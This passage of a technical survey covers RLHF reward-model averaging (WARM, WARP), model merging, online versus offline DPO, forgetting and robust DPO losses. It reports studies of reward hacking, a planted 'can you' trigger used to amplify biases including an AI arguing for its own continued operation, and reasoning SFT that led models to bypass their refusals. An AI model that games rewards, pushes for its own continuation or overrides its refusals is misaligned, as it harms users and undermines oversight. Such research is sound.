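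Sharing part of the training avoids much of this problem. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied copies of a network that received their training data in different random orders. Early in training, standard vision models reached a point after which all copies ended up in the same linearly connected region. Linear mode connectivity means that networks on the straight line between two trained networks perform about as well as the two endpoints. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, state it for the accuracy of two networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with $\lambda$ anywhere between 0 and 1:

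$$\text{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_1 + \lambda\theta_2\big) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\,\text{Acc}(\theta_1) + \lambda\,\text{Acc}(\theta_2)$$

Networks A and B fail this test because their midpoint is almost never right, even though both networks always are. Language models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model usually pass, because pre-training has already determined what each unit does and fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Starting from the same random weights is not enough. Researchers know of this property from observation and have to check for it, since a long or aggressive fine-tuning run could remove it.

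### WARM: one reward model made from several

Google DeepMind developed WARM (weight averaged reward models) to reduce overoptimisation. Ramé and colleagues attributed overoptimisation partly to the policy drifting away from the reward model's training data and partly to inconsistent preference labels. InstructGPT's labellers, for example, agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

The developers first attach a new output layer to an SFT model and train only that layer. They then fine-tune $M$ copies of the model on the same preference pairs with the ordinary reward-model loss. Each copy gets the pairs in a different order and slightly different training settings, such as the learning rate. The copies can also start from different checkpoints of a single SFT run. Finally, the developers average the copies' weights into one reward model and use it in normal RL, without averaging the policy's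 weights.

The older way to combine reward models is to keep all $M$ of them and average their scores, which takes $M$ times as much memory and computation as using one model. If the models' weights are close together, averaging the weights instead gives nearly the same scores. Ramé and colleagues argue that the two methods differ on features that only some of the models have learned.

The argument uses a simplified network with two layers. The first layer detects a feature and the second sets how much it counts, so the feature's effect on the score is the product of the two layers' weights. Suppose one model has learned the feature, with a weight of 1 in both layers, and another has not, with a weight of 0 in both. Averaging their predictions gives the feature an effect of $(1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0)/2 = 0.5$. Averaging their weights gives 0.5 in each layer, so the product is only 0.25.

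If each of many models learns a feature with probability $p$, averaging their predictions multiplies the feature's contribution by $p$, while averaging their weights multiplies it by $p^2$. A feature that every model learns keeps its full contribution either way, but one that a tenth of the models learn keeps a tenth of it when predictions are averaged and a hundredth when weights are averaged. To fit a wrongly labelled pair, a model has to rely on some accidental detail of the text, and different runs tend to use different details. Averaging weights should therefore remove most of what the models memorised from wrong labels. The derivation greatly simplifies real networks by assuming that features don't overlap and that each model either has a feature or lacks it entirely.

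To test this, Ramé and colleagues trained small reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, with 25% of the training labels swapped, and compared the two ways of combining a pair of models. Weight averaging reproduced the wrong label on swapped pairs less often, by up to about 6 percentage points. It was slightly less accurate on correctly labelled training pairs, but more accurate on new summaries written by other models. The argument predicts this pattern, although the advantage on new summaries was at most about 2 points.

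The effect on policies looked much larger. A policy trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. PaLM-L, a larger Google model, judged these comparisons and had also supplied the preference labels for training. The win rate therefore measures how well the policy recovered PaLM-L's preferences, which is a fair test of overoptimisation but only indirect evidence about people's preferences. The result also comes from a single task.

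Since this comparison sets six models against one, some of the gain could come from combining models by any method. Ramé and colleagues also trained policies on averaged predictions, but from only two reward models because of the computation required. Those policies scored lower on a separate, larger reward model than policies trained on the weight average of two models. In all conditions, scores on the larger model eventually collapsed during training. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak score.

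### A bias that every reward model learns

If all the component models make the same mistake, then $p = 1$ and $p^2 = 1$, so averaging does not reduce it. For example, if several reward models all rely on the length of a summary, a case Ramé and colleagues gave, their average probably will too.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on a case of this kind. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave a good answer that mentioned "AI" about half the time, whether or not this was relevant, and otherwise gave a poor answer without the word. They then sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the best and worst as a preference pair.

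In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. But when two responses were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually chose the one without the word. Human raters who repeated the labelling task produced the same imbalance. The labels were therefore correct, because the preferred answers were better, but nothing in the data indicated that the quality of the answers mattered and the word did not.

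Hahm and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on these pairs, along with WARM and two other designs meant to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is designed to discard information that does not help predict preferences, and RRM adds pairs in which the rejected response comes from a different prompt. They tested each reward model on matched responses that differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", then used it to train the policy with PPO. The policy mentioned "AI" in 19% of its responses before PPO.

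| Reward model | Prefers the response with "AI" | Highest share of responses with "AI" during PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 100% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |

Of the three special designs, WARM led to the fastest increase in the bias. But its answers also beat those of the original policy more than 90% of the time, compared with 64% for InfoRM and 70% for RRM. InfoRM and RRM limited the bias mainly by limiting improvement in general.

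Hahm and colleagues do not report the preferences of the individual models averaged in WARM, but all of them were trained on the same pairs, so they very probably shared the bias. The scores also suggest why WARM favoured "AI" more consistently than the ordinary reward model. Mentioning "AI" raised the score by about the same amount on average in both, 0.61 for the ordinary model and 0.64 for WARM, but the standard deviation of all scores was 1.68 for the ordinary model and only 0.97 for WARM. Averaging the weights may have removed features that varied from run to run and kept the shared bias, leaving fewer accidental differences to outweigh the word "AI". This would be the same mechanism that helped with randomly swapped labels.

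An unbiased reward model would not have solved the problem either. Four independent reward models usually scored the matched response without "AI" higher. Selecting the best of up to 16 samples from the original policy with these models still increased the bias, because the policy's better answers were the ones that mentioned "AI". The bias also grew with a newly trained reward model when only 5% of its training pairs linked the word to the better answer and the rest were ordinary data.

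Similar experiments amplified sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Tesla, and arguments by the AI for its own continued operation. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between bias and quality into their models, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. Their result still narrows the claim for WARM, which can reduce the influence of errors that differ between training runs but cannot identify an error that every run learns from the preference data.

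### Rewarded soups: one set of policies for many preferences

Researchers had begun to average policies before WARM averaged reward models. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started from the problem that no single reward captures what everyone wants. They fine-tuned separate policies on different rewards and interpolated between their weights. With two policies, this gives

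$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2$$

A developer can then choose $\lambda$ after training, according to how much a user cares about each reward.

Suppose a policy has a single weight $\theta$ and two rewards, $R_1 = 1 - \theta^2$ for helpfulness and $R_2 = 1 - (1-\theta)^2$ for brevity. Training on the first reward leads to $\theta = 0$, and training on the second leads to $\theta = 1$. Interpolating between the two policies gives these results:

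| $\lambda$ | Helpfulness | Brevity | Score for a user who weights them 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The midpoint scores 0.75 on both rewards, whereas switching at random between the two original policies would average 0.5 on each. For the 70/30 user, $\lambda = 0.3$ gives the best score that any value of $\theta$ could achieve, so training a third policy on the combined reward would not improve on it. The match is exact only because both rewards fall off at the same rate around their peaks. With real models it can hold only approximately, and only if no part of the path between the policies performs poorly.

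A developer using this method still has to identify what people disagree about, choose the rewards, and find out how much each user values them. Each reward can contain the errors described above.

### WARP: averaging at three points in RL

In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of policies trained to maximise the same reward, to gain more reward for a given KL divergence from the SFT model. They used Gemma 7B and merged weights at three points.

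The first merge takes place during RL. In the KL penalty, WARP replaces the frozen reference model with a moving average of the policy's own weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + \mu\,\theta, \qquad \mu = 0.01$$

After 69 updates, the starting model accounts for only half of this average. The penalty therefore mostly limits how fast the policy moves, rather than how far it eventually goes. When Ramé and colleagues kept the starting model as the reference, the reward levelled off early. Without a penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but the KL divergence became very large within a few steps, which they interpret as reward hacking.

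For the second merge, they trained two policies separately, changing only the order of the prompts. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes that training made to the starting weights. The two changes turned out to be almost perpendicular. If each has a length of 1, their ordinary average has a length of only 0.71, so it undoes part of the training. Spherical interpolation preserves the length:

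$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between the changes, and WARP calculates it separately for each layer. With an angle of 90° and $\lambda = 0.5$, each change gets a coefficient of 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the merged change has a length of 1. The merged policy earned more reward than either original, with a slightly higher KL divergence.

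The third merge moves the result part of the way back to the starting point:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{slerp}}$$

WARP normally uses $\eta = 0.3$, which keeps 30% of the change. For small changes in the weights, the reward grows roughly in proportion to the change and the KL divergence grows roughly with its square, so keeping 30% of a small change would keep about 30% of the extra reward but only about 9% of the divergence. In the experiments, the divergence also fell proportionally more than the reward. The resulting model becomes the starting point for another round of all three steps.

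The researchers compared their policies with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral. Responses scored 0.5 if judged slightly better than Mixtral's, 1 if better and 1.5 if much better. Worse responses received negative scores.

| Model | Average score against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's released version | 0.08 |
| One RL run with the moving-average reference | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.13 |
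| WARP, three rounds | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.17 |

The second and third merges account for the rise from 0.07 to 0.13, although WARP needed two RL runs for it. Three rounds take 46,000 training steps, compared with 9,000 for one standard run, so the table does not show what merging adds at the same computing budget. After three rounds, WARP also scored 66.8% on a school maths benchmark, compared with 55.6% for the released Gemma. Google trained the released model separately, so merging may not explain the whole difference.

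*Model Soup for Better RLHF* also proposes weight averaging, arguing that a frozen reference model confines the policy to a narrow region of weights. At each training step, online merging optimisers combine the RL update with the direction in which SFT moved the pre-trained model. According to Yadav and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 had used merging to build their models by late 2024.

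### Merging back towards the pre-trained model

WARP's last step moves the weights back towards those of the model that entered RL. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) went back further, interpolating between released instruction-tuned models and their pre-trained base models without any new training. A weight of $\lambda = 1$ gives the instruction-tuned model and $\lambda = 0$ the pre-trained one.

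They wanted to restore calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in its answers but right only 40% of the time, its calibration error is 0.5. Post-training increased this error in every model they tested. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose from 0.02 to 0.53 on a difficult knowledge benchmark, while accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. On a set of hard science questions, post-training raised the Gemma models' average confidence from around 40% to over 90% without a matching improvement in accuracy.

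Merging reversed much of the damage. The table gives two results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, pre-trained | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | Accuracy, merged | Calibration error, instruction-tuned | Calibration error, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks), $\lambda = 0.9$ | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| GPQA (science questions), $\lambda = 0.7$ | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 | 0.065 |

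The merged model was more accurate than both of its parents on each benchmark. Its margins over the better parent are small enough that picking the best of several values of $\lambda$ could explain them, but the improvement in calibration is much too large to explain that way. Larger models also gained more accuracy. The best merges of Gemma 3 12B and 27B beat the instruction-tuned versions by more than 4 percentage points on the knowledge benchmark.

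A merged model also predicted the distribution of people's answers to a question better, scoring 20.4 on a test of this, compared with 18.2 for the instruction-tuned model and 7.7 for the pre-trained one. Post-training that makes a model overconfident may therefore also make it worse at representing disagreement, and merging can recover some of that ability.

Despite these gains, the merged models followed instructions less well and had higher toxicity scores as the pre-trained model's share increased. Scores for hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. Hu and colleagues point out that no merged model was less safe than the pre-trained model, which anyone can already download. But pre-trained models have had no safety training, so a merged model could meet that standard even after losing most of the post-trained model's safety.

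### Larger models and unsafe components

Most early studies of merging used small models and combined only two or three of them. Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments with Google's PaLM-2 at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. They fine-tuned up to eight specialists from the same model, each on a different kind of task, such as summarisation or sentiment analysis. They scored each merged model relative to the specialists, so a score of 1 means that the merged model did as well as the specialists on the specialists' tasks.

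Larger models were easier to merge, and so were specialists that started from an instruction-tuned model. At 8 billion parameters, merging eight specialists instead of two lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.39 when they started from the pre-trained model, but only from 0.91 to 0.86 when they started from the instruction-tuned one. Merges of eight large specialists often did better on new kinds of task than a single model trained on all eight specialities together. At 64 billion parameters, simple averaging worked about as well as more complex methods designed to stop the specialists' changes from interfering with one another.

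This is good evidence that merging can help capabilities carry over to new tasks, and that the benefit isn't limited to small models. The study did not measure refusals, honesty or resistance to jailbreaks, so it can't show whether aligned behaviour carries over in the same way.

The high scores also weaken the argument that averaging discards whatever only one component has learned. Each specialist had trained on a different task, yet the merged models kept most of the specialists' performance. The instruction-tuned starting model could probably do some of these tasks already, which would explain part of the result. Even so, a developer cannot assume that merging will remove a harmful behaviour that only one component has. If merging preserves a specialist's skill at summarising, it may also preserve another component's tendency to answer dangerous questions.

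Direct evidence on this point is thin. Hu and colleagues measured a rise in toxicity from merging with a model that had never learned to be safe, but they did not test components trained to be harmful. They recommend rigorous safety testing of any merged model, even when merging has improved its accuracy and calibration.

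## Learning from the model's own samples and staying close to the starting model

WARP pulls a policy's weights back towards the starting model after training. RL can also keep the policy close to the starting model during training, through the KL penalty, and it trains on text the model has just generated. When a model trained with RL does better than one trained with DPO or SFT, researchers often credit either the penalty or the training on the model's own samples. The two effects are hard to separate, because a model that learns only from its own samples tends to stay near its starting point even without a penalty.

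### An answer that never appears in the data

DPO's derivation starts from the KL-regularised objective, so many researchers treated DPO as equivalent to RL. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that the two can differ sharply when the preference data leave out some responses. Their analysis relies on coverage, which limits how much more likely a policy can make a response than the reference model that generated the data:

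$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le K$$

Global coverage means that one value of $K$ works for every policy, so the reference model must give a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might produce. Partial coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that offline losses such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee good performance, while partial coverage is enough for online RL.

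Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C, so C never appears in a preference pair. If A's reward is 1, B's is 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy gives A 0.881 and B 0.119. If DPO training instead produces a policy that gives A 0.797, B 0.108 and C 0.095, the ratio of A to B is the same as in the best policy, so the DPO loss is the same. The scores that this policy implies for A and B are only 0.05 too low, yet it produces C almost a tenth of the time, and the data contain no evidence of whether C is good. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite because the reference model gives C zero probability.

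A real language model gives every response a nonzero probability, which keeps the divergence finite, but $K$ can still be enormous. If the reference model gave C a probability of one in a billion, the new policy would have made it 95 million times as likely. RL would correct this, because the policy would generate C about one time in ten, and each time the KL penalty would subtract about 9 points from C's score.

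The correction fails if the reward model gives C a score high enough to outweigh the penalty, so the guarantee for RL assumes a limit on the scores. Song and colleagues prove that if scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the optimised policy is at most $2R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the bound is 40 nats, which allows a great deal of drift. They acknowledge that even a policy with bounded KL divergence can make some responses exponentially more likely.

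HyPO addresses DPO's weakness by adding a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy, while still learning preferences from the fixed pairs. On Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge, and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The fresh samples need no labels and carried no information about quality, so the gain must have come from controlling drift. However, HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's, so drift does not explain all of RL's advantage.

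Training can improve a model by moving probability to an answer outside the data. Suppose A is a vague reply, B is fairly specific and C is very specific, and the model represents specificity as a single feature. Each reply starts with a probability of one third, and the model learns from pairs in which people prefer B to A. Training that raises the weight on specificity could change the probabilities to 0.09 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.67 for C. B becomes less likely although people preferred it to A. The model has generalised correctly if people do want the most specific reply, but the same change would do harm if very specific replies were worse. Song and colleagues use a similar three-answer example to explain how DPO can improve a model while lowering the probability of both responses in a pair.

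### Judging may be easier to learn than generating

Coverage is one reason to expect online training to outperform offline training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reason to expect them to perform equally well. Developers usually train the reward model and the policy from the same SFT model on the same preference pairs. Training a reward model on those pairs can lose information about what people want, but can't add any. Sampling from the policy can't add any either, because the reward model labels the samples.

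They prove that online and offline training produce the same policy if the policies and reward models can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Both methods maximise the likelihood of the preference data. The proof does not depend on coverage. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result, which concerns policies that fit the data closely but imperfectly. Their result also assumes a limit on the reward model's scores, which DPO's implicit rewards lack.

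In practice, online and offline training did not tie. Swamy and colleagues trained summarisation models from the Pythia series with DPO both ways, using the same loss and settings. The offline runs used human preference pairs. For the online runs, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current model, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human pairs, and used the best and worst as a new pair. Online training did clearly better, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

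They then tested several explanations for the gap:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training keeps the policy closer to the reference model | Use the same KL regularisation in both conditions | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts in online training | Win rates barely improved |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Train everything on samples from one SFT model | Online training still improved the offline DPO model |
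| Reward models judge unfamiliar responses better | Compare them with DPO's implicit rewards | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar responses |

The last result doesn't explain why a reward model should learn more from the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A judge might need only a few features, such as whether the summary mentions the main point, while a writer has to choose every word. If training finds simple functions from less data, the reward model will be accurate before a directly trained policy is. RL then has to search only the policies that are best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all policies. DPO doesn't get this advantage because its implicit reward is built from the policy's own token probabilities, so learning that reward is as hard as learning to write.

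Some evidence supports the premise. When the researchers used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

They also predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as generating. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, and online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's version. To judge by this measure, a model would have to have learned the reference text, and then it could also write that text out. Online training did not improve the score, but another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the models had not reached a ceiling.

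Coverage would also predict the result of the two-word test, because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of them. Coverage explains the ROUGE-L result less easily, because those summaries were of normal length. But a reward model that can't learn ROUGE-L will give poor labels, so any theory that attributes the gains to accurate reward models would predict failure in that case.

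On ordinary summarisation, Swamy and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline DPO stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of preference data. Their explanation implies that the gap should disappear with enough data, since the policy would eventually learn everything directly from the pairs. They suggest that the available dataset is far too small for this, so the prediction remains untested. The experiments cover only summarisation, and the size of the gap may be quite different for refusals or honesty.

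### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training on a new task can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with many settings for each method, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, models trained with GRPO and no KL penalty kept nearly all their earlier ability, while SFT models lost a substantial part of it.

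To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers built a small experiment in which they could train networks to convergence. A network first learned to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even and to classify pictures of clothing. They then continued training on the digits alone and measured the loss of accuracy on clothing. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

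$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. A developer can compute it without data from the old tasks, so it is a practical warning sign of forgetting.

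The digit task also illustrates why RL stays closer to the starting model than SFT does. The network answers with a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even image. Suppose that for one such image it initially gives "4" a probability of 0.3, "8" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits a total of 0.6. RL rewards "4" and "8" equally, so in the ideal case it removes the wrong answers and keeps the 3:1 ratio, giving 0.75 and 0.25. SFT on labels that are always "8" moves all the probability to "8". Both policies always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the starting policy, KL(new ‖ start), is 0.92 nats for RL and 2.30 for SFT.

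Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the correct policy closest to the starting model. One condition is that the set of policies is convex, which is generally not true of neural networks. In the proof, "closest" means the lowest KL divergence with the new policy first, but the KL divergence with the starting model first predicts forgetting best. The difference matters little in the digit experiment, where the divergence used in the proof still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting.

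Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own samples and makes wrong answers less likely. To test which difference reduces forgetting, the researchers trained on the chemistry questions with four methods. GRPO and a version of RL that used only correct samples both caused little forgetting. SFT and SimPO caused more, although SimPO also uses wrong answers. Using the model's own samples therefore mattered more than using negative examples. But RL was not essential for reducing forgetting. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

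Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown, then measured the average drop on the other tasks, which included two safety benchmarks. SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

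| Model and target task | SFT: gain on target | SFT: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain on target | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

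Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm that lacks GRPO's advantage estimate learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data rather than to the penalty.

The samples don't have to be perfectly up to date. SFT on correct answers that the model had generated before training still caused severe forgetting. But when the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and accuracy on the target task was at least comparable to that of ordinary SFT. This takes much less compute than sampling at every step. The results also suggest that the looser use of "on-policy", which covers pairs sampled once from the SFT model, can hide an important difference between sampling once and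 resampling during training.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks (about 27% of the variation). GRPO had both the smallest divergences and the smallest drops, but the pattern was less regular within SFT. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MMLU, using its own earlier answers produced a larger drop than using the bigger model's answers (34.6 points against 28.9), despite a smaller divergence (39.3 against 48.4).

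Chen and colleagues' 27% is not directly comparable with Shenfeld and colleagues' 71%. Chen and colleagues pooled tasks whose typical KL divergences differed by more than a factor of ten, and a single straight line fits such data poorly. They also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Still, a developer would need to check how KL divergence relates to forgetting on their task before using the divergence alone to estimate how much the model has forgotten.

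A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests when on-policy training might stop protecting old abilities. They represented old knowledge and a new task as two peaks in a probability distribution. When the policy had a separate peak for each, an RL-like objective moved the new peak to its target and left the old one largely intact, while an SFT-like objective took probability from the old peak. When the policy had only one peak, the RL-like objective caused slightly more forgetting. It also began to cause forgetting in the two-peak case when the new target was far from anything the policy already did.

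### Transfer from supervised fine-tuning, and its cost

Keeping old abilities is different from extending new behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model to admit uncertainty when it gives medical advice. If the model can still solve maths problems afterwards, it has retained an ability. If it also starts to admit uncertainty about legal questions, the new value has generalised. A model that changed only its medical answers would show no forgetting, but it would fail a test of generalisation. Staying close to the starting model is therefore weak evidence that a value will spread. OpenAI's trait-training experiment found that values rewarded through RL spread widely, but it had no offline version for comparison.

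*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether newly learned reasoning skills, rather than values, transfer. It started from pre-trained base models, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues started their language-model experiments from instruction-tuned ones. The training data were 20,480 maths problems with long chains of thought from Qwen3-32B, filtered for correct answers. The table shows how Qwen3-14B-Base changed during SFT, averaged over three runs, with 80 steps per pass through the data.

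| Test | Before training | 20 steps | 80 steps | 640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

After one pass of SFT on maths data, the model was better at maths, slightly better at other reasoning and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, all four scores were above their starting values. The early dip coincided with very long, unproductive responses, which became shorter as the model improved. Earlier studies that reported poor transfer from SFT may have stopped training too soon.

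Longer training did not help with every dataset or model. When Ren and colleagues replaced the generated solutions with human-written ones of mixed quality, the coding score fell to 20.4%, well below where it started. But training on long solutions to the Countdown game raised the score on competition maths from 14.7% to 41.7%, though the game involves only simple arithmetic. The model had apparently learned general habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Smaller models gained less from the same maths data, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model mostly learned to write at length.

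SFT also beat GRPO on all five reasoning benchmarks when both methods used the same base model, problems, batch size and number of updates. SFT scored 66.0% on competition maths and 55.1% on coding, compared with 19.7% and 44.0% for the better of two GRPO runs. Results on general abilities such as instruction following were mixed.

This comparison doesn't show that SFT is the better objective. The SFT model learned from worked solutions by a model more than twice its size, while the GRPO model had to find its own solutions and received only a reward. Ren and colleagues also did not match total computation, and they note that GRPO is sensitive to reward design. But the result is a reason to be cautious about the opposite claim, that RL generalises and SFT merely memorises. A method that stays close to the model's own samples misses some of the benefit of learning from a stronger teacher.

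The same training made the model less safe. Ren and colleagues tested it on 300 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4.1 gave the response the highest harmfulness score. The attack success rate rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. When they trained on the same problems and final solutions but removed the long reasoning, the rate rose only to 23.3%, so the maths itself was not the main cause. But removing the reasoning also removed much of the training text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasoning's style from the effect of its amount.

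The responses suggest how the reasoning could have done this. Before training, the base model often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, it tended to begin with a warning, justify helping "for educational purposes" and then supply the harmful details. An automated search for such phrases flagged 67.3% of its responses, compared with 31.0% after training without long reasoning and 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusal as another obstacle. If so, persistence had generalised from maths to harmful requests, where it was unwanted.

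The starting model was a base model, so the training weakened refusals learned from pre-training text rather than from dedicated safety training. Chen and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on safety benchmarks, but they averaged the reported drops with those in maths and other skills. Ren and colleagues compared against GRPO on reasoning and general abilities but not on harmful requests, so their results don't show whether RL on the same problems would have preserved more of the refusals.

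## Losses built for wrong labels, shifted data and attacks

The maths training that weakened refusals in Ren and colleagues' experiment used the ordinary SFT loss, which has no term for safety. Some researchers design the training to protect against a particular threat, such as mislabelled pairs or hostile prompts. The protection works only if their assumptions about the threat are roughly right.

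### Labels flipped at a known rate

The simplest assumption is that every preference label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. Let $m$ be the DPO margin in favour of the response labelled better, and let $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) looked for a loss whose average over random flips equals the DPO loss on correct labels.

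One way to find it is to combine the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite label, as $aL(m) + bL(-m)$. If $m^*$ is the margin in favour of the response that is really better, the average over flips is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]\,L(m^*) + \big[\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b\big]\,L(-m^*)$$

The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives robust DPO (rDPO):

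$$L_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With 20% of labels flipped, rDPO's two weights are 4/3 and −1/3. If the policy favours the better response by a margin of 0.5, the clean DPO loss is 0.474. The rDPO loss is 0.307 if the label is correct and 1.141 if it is flipped. The average is $0.8 \times 0.307 + 0.2 \times 1.141 = 0.474$, the same as the clean loss. Ordinary DPO would average 0.574.

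An older correction, conservative DPO (cDPO), uses $(1-\varepsilon)L(m) + \varepsilon L(-m)$. The plus sign makes it act in the opposite direction. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and flipping 20% of the labels lowers this to 74% in the data. The losses then have these minimums:

| Loss | Implied preference for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 90% | 2.20 |
| DPO, flipped labels | 74% | 1.05 |
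| cDPO, flipped labels | 64% | 0.59 |
| rDPO, flipped labels | 90% | 2.20 |

cDPO makes the policy more cautious, while rDPO recovers the original preference. But rDPO needs the right flip rate. If the developer assumes 20% and the true rate is 30%, rDPO corrects too little and arrives at 77%. If the true rate is only 10%, it would need a preference rate of 103%, which is impossible, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit.

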